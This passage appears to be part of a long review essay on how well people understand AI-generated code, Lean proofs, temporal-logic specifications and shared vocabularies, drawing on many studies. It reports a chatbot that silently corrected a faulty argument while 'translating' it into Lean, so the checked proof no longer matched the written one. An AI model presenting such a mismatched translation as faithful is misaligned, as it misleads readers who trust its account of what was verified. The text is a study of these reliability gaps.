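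### How much understanding people need

Some people are content not to understand the code. Eleven of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were happy to leave simple, non-critical or easily verified tasks to a model. One of the students who built the game asked why anyone should learn this when an AI can do it. If an agent can also repair and extend the code later, nobody may ever need to understand it.

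People can leave understanding the code to an agent only while the agent can do it. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) found in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* that agents succeeded less often as they had to compare more code to find what two parts of a program had in common, even though the edits stayed small. Six of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed had experienced this kind of failure. They repeatedly pasted an error message into the chat and got new code that produced another error, and they ended up with neither a working program nor a better understanding of the problem.

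It is also hard to predict which programs will need a person's attention. Seven interviewees avoided models for hobby projects or when learning something new, because they wanted to stay in control or learn the material properly. Others expected the difference in comprehension to grow with the size of the program. This is plausible, but the experiments with a comparison group used programs that fit on a few screens.

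The results may also understate how well people can understand generated code. Participants in both the game and the Java experiments didn't expect the questions. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments outside programming in which relying on an external aid harmed people's memory, but the harm almost disappeared when people knew that a memory test was coming. A developer who expects to maintain a program for years might read it far more carefully than a student earning extra credit. Surprising participants was still reasonable, since people at work often don't know that they will have to return to a piece of code.

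Most of the models were old as well. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B date from early 2025, and Code Llama from 2023. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its users have fewer reasons to look closely at its code, and it can produce much more code from a single request. It may also write clearer code and better explanations. Nobody has repeated one of these experiments with an old and a new model to find out which of these effects is larger.

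### Closer review, simpler code and graphs

Balepur and colleagues looked for habits that went with better comprehension among the 27 students who built the game with an agent. Those who at some point accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions. Those who at some point let edits be accepted automatically, by sending a new request without reviewing them, averaged 62%. This is weak evidence that agents should make people review each file, because the groups had only seven and six students, and the students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on a web programming test beforehand. They still scored lower than the students who had written the code themselves, who averaged about 84% across the four kinds of question.

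Comprehension varied similarly with how students phrased their requests. Those who used technical terms, naming the page element and the variable to display in it, averaged 74%, while those who copied the requirements into the prompt averaged 65%. The groups overlap heavily, since 25 of the 27 students copied a requirement at least once. The researchers write that copying went with the lowest comprehension, but in their table the six students who asked the agent to explain the project had the lowest average, 64%. Presumably these students asked because they were already lost, and asking didn't bring their scores up to the level of the others.

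Among students with the chatbot, those who asked for a specific snippet or for advice on structuring a step averaged 83% to 85%, while those who asked it to fix something averaged 78%. This fits the idea that people learn more when they have already worked out what they need to know, but more capable programmers are also likely to ask more precise questions.

Simpler code is another possible remedy. Students whose JavaScript was shorter and had a smaller share of comments understood it better. Some agents comment nearly every line, which makes a file longer without making it much clearer. But longer code may also be a symptom of poor understanding, since weaker students may have let the agent add code they didn't need. A proper test would give everyone the same game in a short and a long version. However, several students said that comments and well-named functions showed them where to add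 new features. One added that they still found it hard to understand everything because they hadn't fully reviewed the code.

People can't realistically read every line of a large program, so they may need an overview instead. Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-Guide*, tested a graph of a project inside a code editor with 16 people. Oertel and colleagues report that it shifted developers' comprehension of agent-written projects towards the relationships between components. This could help someone judge where a change will have effects. However, the shift may not be an overall gain, because people could learn more about how the parts connect but less about what each part does.

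Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already had a simpler remedy, which was to ask for less code at a time. This is easy to try and would be easy to test by comparing one large request with ten small ones, but none of these studies made that comparison.

### Project notes for agents

A team can also write down what it knows about its code in a context file, which holds plain-text notes and has a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Coding agents load this file at the start of each session because they have no memory of the project. It often lists where things are in the project and which parts are allowed to use which others. The file is a shared artefact and could serve as a written form of common ground.

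Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked the accuracy of such notes in 3,346 open-source projects. The notes named 41,090 locations. A program couldn't find 5.3% of them, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, many of these were examples or placeholders. They estimate that 2.2% of the locations were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for people. When a code change made a location out of date, someone corrected the notes in 61% of cases, most often as part of the same change.

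Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Of the 184 rules that the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed false. One rule barred agents from using a library in the business code, which already used it in 107 places. The true share is probably higher, because the checking program missed violations in 5 of 40 sampled rules that it had passed.

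In the cases that Ghimire and Damian examined, the false rules often described the team's goals for the code, such as no longer using a library that it was phasing out. A new colleague who noticed 107 exceptions would ask about them, but an agent has the rule in its notes and the exceptions in the code, usually with nothing to indicate that the rule is a goal. The researchers suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. New violations were rare, even though such a conflict might be expected to make agents break the rules more often. Violations appeared in 0.29% of changes made with an agent's help and 0.16% of other changes, a difference based on only 14 violations and well within chance.

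A file of notes can be accurate even if no one on the team understands the program. One person may have written it, perhaps with an agent's help, and about a quarter of the files showed signs of an agent's involvement from the start. Ghimire and Damian compared the notes with the code, but not with what developers know. A useful next experiment would have developers work on an unfamiliar project, giving only some of them the notes beforehand, and then ask all of them to explain the result.

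## Machine-checked proofs and formal statements

A program can check whether the files named in a team's notes exist, but it can't check most of what the notes say about the code. A formal proof is a shared artefact that a computer can check completely. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even read it, but they do have to read the statement it proves.

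### What the computer checks and what people have to read

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. The statement is the claim to be proved, written using definitions from the author's own files or from Mathlib, a large library that experts have vetted. The proof is a series of steps. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

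Here is a statement that looks obviously true:

```
theorem back_again (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of them are negative, so Lean gives 0 whenever a subtraction would go below zero. For example, 2 - 3 is 0. Most readers would take the line to mean that subtracting 1 and adding it back changes nothing, which is false for 0.

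| n | n - 1 | n - 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The statement fails at n = 0, so nobody can prove it, and the failed attempt might alert the author to the problem. A misleading statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. For example, Lean would accept a proof of the absurd-sounding statement "Some natural number n satisfies n - 1 = n", because it defines 0 - 1 as 0 for natural numbers.

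Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a line of Lean that seems to say this but allows zeros, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Someone who knows Lean would easily spot the mistake, but other statements take much more reading to check. One company's system proved the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

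Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that the system proved it. This reasoning makes sense for a complete list, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. It wouldn't work for the statement about n - 1 = n, which can be proved only because of the unexpected definition.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

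The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted only of Lean code, with no paper.

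The code was 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, using four questions Buzzard had published the week before.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it |
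| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the two |
| Could it be exploiting a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, some in other programming languages, accepted the proof |

Only the first question required people to read any mathematics, and they had done so in advance. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It is also short: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean assigns it a value anyway, much as it does for 2 - 3.

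The fourth question is reasonable because earlier in the year Lean's kernel had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate set of checks on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines. It also passed Rubinstein's checks.

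### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Everyone can now rely on the theorem, and mathematicians can use it straight away because many results in number theory assume it. Learning why it is true is much harder. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions. Alpöge explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute would take about two years of full-time work, and number theory takes longer than that to read. Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Terence Tao ranked the proof the least "digested" of three results announced that day.

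Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, two days after the proof came out, was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A mistake in the guide wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it could mislead someone trying to learn how the proof works.

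The 76,000-line version may help, though length is a poor measure of how easy a proof is to understand. Sernau's rewrite also has an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

People can read an ordinary written proof without finding its mistakes. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft, according to Torres, but people using AI models pointed out problems to Vakil within about eight hours.

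### A written proof beside the checked one

When a model supplies both a written proof and a Lean proof, checking one does not check the other, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the original argument was sound.

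Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five because it takes a different route. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and Lean still confirms the final theorem. The paper's proof may be a good argument, but it doesn't describe the proof that Lean checked, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 doesn't describe how Claude added the numbers.

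Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main result. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers can easily mistake "comes with Lean code" for "checked in Lean".

### When a model writes the statement

Experts had studied the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for years, but someone with a new result needs a new statement and may well ask a model to write it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify their own results.

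Models have been less reliable at writing formal statements than formal proofs. *FormalTCS* (2026) reports that experts building a set of test problems in theoretical computer science had to revise 31% of the formal statements that models drafted, but only 15% of the formal proofs. This is unsurprising, since Lean rejects a faulty proof but accepts any well-formed statement.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured this gap on 227 university-level statements. With one AI agent, 87.2% of the Lean versions compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as having the same meaning as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejections were real errors. Newer models did far better. A review of the 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found only 4 real errors. However, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and the review would have missed any errors in translations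 the judges had accepted. Research-level statements that depend on thousands of lines of new definitions are probably also harder to translate.

Someone still has to read the result, and most experiments on how well people do this have used temporal logic rather than Lean.

### Misreading "until"

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time, such as how a robot may move. In the version called LTL, G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) means that x holds at least once, and X(x) means that x holds at the next step. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying how people understand LTL after a speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to it and an audience with some knowledge of the subject didn't notice.

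The researchers used one class of students to find linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas that people often got wrong, then tested those formulas on three other groups, all with some training in LTL.

| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Putting English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

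The error rates are presumably higher than for ordinary formulas, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. Reading was easier than writing for every group, which is encouraging if models are going to do the writing. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven.

The "until" operator, U, caused many of the mistakes. "Red U Green" means that the green light eventually comes on and the red light stays on up to that point. About half of the 57 students missed that green has to come on. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on. The English sentence "red is on until green is on" leaves both points open, so a reader who translates the formula that way could have either misunderstanding without anyone noticing.

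Another formula required that whenever red is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the one after. A light that never comes on also satisfies this rule, just as a program that always returned an empty list satisfied GPT-4's specification for shared elements. Eight people missed this case and wrote that red blinks forever.

### Formulas, decision trees and English

Knowing what each symbol means is only part of checking a specification. The reader also has to work out whether everything it allows is acceptable. Suppose a player in a game starts at home and has to fetch a flag and bring it back. A specification might say:

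```
F[0,20](at flag) and F[0,40](at home)
```

This means the player is at the flag at some time in the first 20 steps and at home at some time in the first 40. The player is already at home at step 0, so a plan that fetches the flag and never returns would satisfy the specification, even though the specification sounds right.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people 30 similar problems that used a temporal logic with time limits. Each problem showed a capture-the-flag board and a specification for the blue team. People had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They saw each specification as a raw formula, a decision tree or indented English, and earned money for right answers.

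People were right 45% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid. People leaned towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

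The format made no significant difference, although people tended to prefer the English. This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with written paths through mazes, which didn't save people any work. The English version was a nearly literal translation of the symbols, so the reader still had to think through every plan that the rules allowed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a better explanation, such as one that pointed out a losing plan, would help.

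The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score a little higher, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

These results make favourable ratings hard to interpret. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated program specifications written by a language model about as understandable and accurate as reference ones. The study didn't test whether the students could find a wrong specification.

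### Asking people to try out the rules

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people engage more with the specifications. Fifty-five people judged whether each of ten specifications would always lead to a win. One group only read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw plans that met each specification before answering, either three winning plans to call it valid or one losing plan to call it invalid. One of these two groups also learned immediately if a plan broke the rules.

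| | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing plans | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing plans with feedback | 67% | 40 |

With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%. Drawing plans took about twice as long and brought no significant improvement. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers removed those who had given up, so the experiment could reliably detect only gains of roughly 16 points or more.

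The task may also have encouraged the mistake that Siu and colleagues suspected. Finding three winning plans doesn't prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing plan would prove it invalid. When people wrongly approved an invalid specification, their plans usually followed the rules. They had understood the specification well enough to find winning plans but had missed the losing ones.

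People can do better on a narrower task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic learned to use temporal-logic queries to find examples of an AI agent's behavior. They could keep trying queries and watching the results, and they didn't have to rule out every bad outcome.

A computer is much better than people at searching through all the plans a specification allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest having it show people borderline cases, such as plans that only just meet the rules. In the game, it could even find the losing plans itself, because the rules define losing. Outside a game, often only the user knows which outcomes are bad. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which the user supplies this knowledge by labelling example behaviours as acceptable or not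 and, where possible, answering questions in plain language. The computer discards every candidate formula that doesn't fit. As with TiCoder's tests, the user never has to read a formula, but the quality of the final specification is limited by the examples the computer shows.

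## A puzzle solved with and without a shared view

Many experiments on programs and graphs changed several things at once. A cleaner test of what a shared artefact contributes gives every pair the same task and varies only whether one partner can see the other's work. Researchers have run such tests with pairs of people since the 1990s, and more recently with a person paired with a language model.

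### Pairs of people

A view of the work does not always help. In *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003), 25 students repaired a bicycle with advice from a helper. The helper stood beside the student, spoke over an audio link, or had audio plus video from a camera on the student's head. Repairs took about 9 minutes side by side and about 13 minutes with either remote link, so adding video saved no time.

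The camera showed only what the student's head was facing, and the helper couldn't point at anything in the picture. One helper complained, "If I could point to it, it's right there". When a student said "Look at this", the helper might have to ask "Look at what?" Pairs had a picture of the work but had to use part of the conversation to establish what was in it.

*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports an experiment with a simpler task and clearer results. An instructor saw a pattern of four blocks and told a builder in another room how to copy it. Twelve pairs took an average of 51 seconds per puzzle when the instructor could see the builder's work area live, 69 seconds when the picture lagged by three seconds, and 75 seconds when there was no picture. The live view helped most with tartan blocks, which are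 hard to describe. Losing the view slowed the pairs but hardly affected their accuracy, since they solved nearly all the puzzles correctly in every condition.

A shared view can save time in two ways. It helps with grounding, because an instructor who sees the builder pick up the wrong block knows the description failed. It also shows the instructor the state of the task, such as whether a block is in place and the builder is ready for the next one. Words convey both less clearly. One builder without a shared view said "I got it", which could have meant that he understood the description or that he had found the block, and the instructor kept describing the block.

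To separate the two benefits, Gergle and colleagues rotated the instructor's picture of both the work area and the target. The instructor could still compare them and follow the builder's progress, but "on the left" no longer meant the same thing to both people. Pairs took 86 seconds with rotated views and 37 seconds with aligned ones. Pairs with rotated views didn't talk more about whether a step was finished, which suggests they could still follow the task.

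The rotation would have made the instructions harder to give even without a picture of the work area, so the 49-second difference doesn't measure the value of the shared view. The comparison between a live picture and occasional snapshots is more telling, because the live picture helped much more when the views were rotated. Instructors who couldn't rely on "left" and "right" could watch a block move and say "keep going". In another experiment, the researchers shrank the visible area, which makes it harder to follow the whole puzzle but not to describe a single block. They conclude that a shared view helps people follow the puzzle and, independently, helps them describe the blocks.

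### The same puzzle with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues adapted this puzzle for a person and GPT-4.1 communicating by text. The builder had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to arrange four to match a pattern that only the instructor could see. After a practice round, each of the 40 participants did four puzzles, which used the same four pieces in different arrangements. Half of the participants were instructors and the rest were builders. In half of the pairs, the instructor also received a snapshot of the work area each time the builder sent a message. This made four groups of ten people.

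The researchers give an invented example of the kind of exchange they were looking for. The instructor presents a piece by saying "place the red piece at the top", and the builder asks for clarification with "which red piece?" The instructor repairs the description by adding that the piece has three stripes, and the builder accepts it by saying "Done" and asking what comes next. If the description has become common ground, the pair should be able to use it in the next puzzle without discussing it again.

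Pairs with a shared view produced significantly more exact copies of the pattern (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001). But accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the view, even though the pieces were the same each time. The number of words didn't differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.65).

Pairs of people usually make up for a missing view by describing more and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. The chat logs suggest that people asked less because the answers didn't help. When one person building without a shared view asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked what was on the board.

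When pairs had a shared view, builders, whether human or model, asked for fewer clarifications as they went on, but instructors continued to make many repairs. Instructors were apparently spotting wrong pieces in the snapshots and correcting them, without the pair ever agreeing on what to call the pieces. The shared view seems to have helped pairs check their work more than understand each other, even though the drop in questions looks like growing understanding.

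Poelitz and colleagues also say that GPT-4.1 did not retain earlier repairs, but their example is debatable. A person asked it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person had to ask for the rotation again when placing the same piece. But this was a new pattern, and the person had again not mentioned the rotation at first, so even an attentive human partner might have waited to be told.

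### Who adopted whose words

People and GPT-4.1 developed little shared vocabulary. Most of the phrases for the pieces came only from GPT-4.1, and the number they shared fell over the four puzzles. People shortened their descriptions to phrases like "spiral in top left", but GPT-4.1 kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

Some instructors did adopt one habit from the model, which was to refer to pieces by number. To move a piece, GPT-4.1 had to give the piece's number in a line of code, and it mentioned these numbers in its replies. Some instructors then began to write messages such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were short and unambiguous, which saved typing and perhaps prevented misunderstandings. But the instructors did all the adapting. The numbers didn't appear on their screens, so they had to remember them, look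 back through the chat or ask the model for a list.

When giving instructions with a shared view, people used fewer words with each new puzzle, as instructors in human pairs do, but GPT-4.1 did not. Without a shared view, GPT-4.1's instructions reportedly got shorter, which the researchers attributed to its failure to engage with questions. People's instructions stayed about the same length, perhaps because they had worded them carefully from the start.

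### What ten people per group can show

The main result is fairly secure. It compares 20 people who had a shared view with 20 who didn't. Each person did four puzzles, and the statistical test accounted for that repetition. But the result combines both roles, so it doesn't show whether people or GPT-4.1 gained more from seeing the work area.

The other results are weaker. With 20 people per condition, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so pairs without a shared view may well have used more or fewer words than pairs with one. Comparisons within one role have only ten people per condition, which raises that threshold to about 1.3 standard deviations.

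Some of the statistics also look too favourable. The paper reports U statistics of 612.5 and 433 for the drop in clarifications and repairs without a shared view. With ten people in each group, U can't be higher than 100, so the tests must have counted several observations from each person as if they were independent. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.05 for the shortening of GPT-4.1's instructions, but its F statistic and degrees of freedom give 0.058. A language model labelled the clarifications and repairs.

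The comparison with human pairs is also indirect, because the pairs in the earlier experiments spoke aloud and chose from eight blocks instead of 24. Testing human pairs on the same typed puzzle would show how much of the difference came from GPT-4.1.

### Matching baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) included such a group in an experiment with a newer model. One partner saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them by text so that the other could put matching baskets in the same order. The baskets had no obvious names, and neither partner could see the other's screen. Each pair did this four times, with a new order each time. There were 32 human pairs, 39 pairs of a person and GPT-5.2, and 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 with itself.

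| Who described → who placed | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Person → person | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person → GPT-5.2 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 → person | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 |

Only the human pairs improved, and they used fewer words each round. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". These labels were enough for each pair, though they mean nothing to an outsider. This experiment makes it less likely that typing alone explains why people and GPT-4.1 failed to improve at the puzzle.

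GPT-5.2 did worst when it gave the descriptions to a person. In one case, a person questioned it closely for two rounds about a bucket-shaped basket with a dark handle and found the right one both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. The person replied "done" and got it wrong, but couldn't have known that the description didn't fit the target. A shared view might have exposed the mismatch if the model had checked what the person placed.

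Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people and models can converge on shared words, but Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground. That conclusion may be too broad, because they ran the model with its reasoning switched off to keep replies quick. In follow-up tests with reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 got 10 to 12 of the 12 baskets right in every round, with no steady decline, though they still used long descriptions and did not become efficient. The researchers ran each setting at most twice and never with people, but the results suggest that switching reasoning off caused some of the collapse.

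### Inventing a vocabulary together

People and models can develop shared words under more favourable conditions. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), participants learned nonsense words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They then worked with a partner, taking turns to name a picture for the other to pick from four options. Fifteen human pairs improved from 52% right in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Fifteen people paired with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, were right 66% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

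The words that the mixed pairs used became more like those of human pairs than those of pairs of Llama models, so here the model did much of the adapting. The researchers had told the 15 people that their partner was human, and nine believed it.

The researchers' software may have contributed to this success. Whenever either partner used a new word for a picture, the software replaced the old word in a list that it put in Llama's prompt. The list also recorded whether the last attempt with each picture had succeeded. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had to work out from the conversation which descriptions were still in use. An up-to-date glossary might help people and models keep to agreed terms, but the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show it.

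### Watching an agent work

In the puzzle, the instructor could compare each snapshot with a fixed target. People working with an agent on something new have to judge its actions against a goal that may still be changing. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made changes one at a time on a canvas the designer could also edit.

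All ten designers in the first study said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five noticed it had misunderstood the task, and four realized their own instructions had been unclear. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening". Watching the agent thus gave them some of the evidence of understanding that people get from each other in conversation, without their having to read an explanation.

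The agent was much worse at interpreting the designers' actions. It couldn't distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes undid them, so designers who had experienced this stopped intervening. A second version tracked who had changed what and revised its plan when the designer's edits called for it. Twelve designers gave this version 255 requests. They watched it work during 70% of them and edited the canvas alongside it during 34%. They stepped in during 15% of requests because quality had dropped and during 11% because the agent had misread the task. Sometimes its unfinished work gave them a new idea.

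Neither study had a comparison group, and Son and colleagues didn't test whether the designers' predictions were right. A designer who sees a button appear knows what the agent has done, but may still be wrong about why, or about what it will do next. Asking designers to write down the agent's next step before it appeared would have tested their predictions. Some designers seemed aware that they couldn't yet predict the agent. When they didn't know how well it could handle a task, they often watched it from start to finish and held back even when they saw a reason to step in.

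## Passing knowledge between experts and models

The designers who watched an agent work said they could anticipate its next step, but nobody checked. A firmer test of whether knowledge has passed is what the listener can do afterwards. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, made this a standard for machine learning in 1988.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates Michie's three levels of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner explains it to people, who then perform measurably better than if they had studied the examples alone. Muggleton and colleagues first reached the third level in a 2018 experiment. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a relation from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the definition that a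 program had learned.

A correct explanation can still fail this test or even do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), people learned simple two-player games, some with explanations of what a program had learned. Simple enough explanations helped, but people given overly demanding ones did worse than people who learned unaided. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) suggests that harm occurs when learners have to search through more possible rules than their working memory can handle.

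### Teaching people to find a faulty gate

In earlier work on ultra-strong learning, experts had to prepare explanations by hand for each new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write them instead. The explanations taught people how to choose a good test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit.

Each circuit has batteries, gates and a light bulb that has gone out because exactly one gate is faulty. A gate passes on current only if it receives current from all its incoming cables. To test the circuit, a person supplies power to a cable partway through. If the bulb lights up, the fault is before that cable; otherwise, it is somewhere else.

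A good test rules out about half of the suspect gates, whatever the result. The researchers scored each choice by the information it could be expected to give:

p = gates in the smaller group ÷ all suspect gates

Score = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. The researchers then rescaled the scores so the best available test in each problem scored 1.

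A system called Hopper learned the strategy as five short logic programs, each building on the one before. Two code-writing models put the programs into plain English, and a reasoning model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models rated the candidate explanations, and the researchers chose the final one from the top quarter after checking for technical errors.

They recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Everyone had three lessons, on finding the gates that power only one bulb, dividing the gates by what a test would reveal, and choosing the best test. Forty people had only the exercises and feedback. Another 62 also saw the generated explanations, and 42 saw short explanations written by experts.

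Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about a blocked water system and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The halving strategy works in all three types, so the water and list problems tested whether people had learned a general method.

### What the learners gained

In the preregistered analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). One of these groups had expert-written explanations, so neither kind of explanation met Michie's standard.

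The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since groups of this size are only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Even the people without explanations were told in their exercises what a lit or dark bulb meant, and they saw a worked example before the circuit problems. Explanations therefore had less to add than if those people had studied bare examples.

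Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. On the circuit problems, this group did about 1.1 standard deviations better with expert-written explanations than with no explanation, and about 1.0 better than with generated explanations. Generated explanations were no better than none.

These results are much less reliable than the registered ones. The researchers then divided people by reading time and found that expert-written explanations helped slower readers with lists but quicker readers with the harder water problems. If you divide 144 people in enough ways, some subgroup will probably show a benefit by chance. The first division is also questionable because the trials came after the lessons, so a high first score may partly reflect a good explanation.

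### One rule and its explanation

Ai and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations were too complex for the task, and the third lesson supports this. The learned rule is to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The expert-written explanation of this rule is 38 words long, while the generated one is about 320. The generated explanation introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and goes through five steps before comparing the method to binary search. It's all correct, but the reader has to learn several new terms to understand one idea.

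The explanation for the second lesson has a more basic problem, which a small invented circuit can show. Gate 3 appears on both lines but is a single gate, and C is the cable to test:

```
battery --> [gate 1] --C--> [gate 3] --> bulb
battery --> [gate 2] -----> [gate 3]
```

Supplying power at C makes up for a fault in gate 1. If the bulb lights, gate 1 is faulty; otherwise, the fault is in gate 2 or gate 3.

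| | How to form the first group | First group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule, in words | Gates whose outgoing cables all lead to C | Gate 1 | Gates 2 and 3 |
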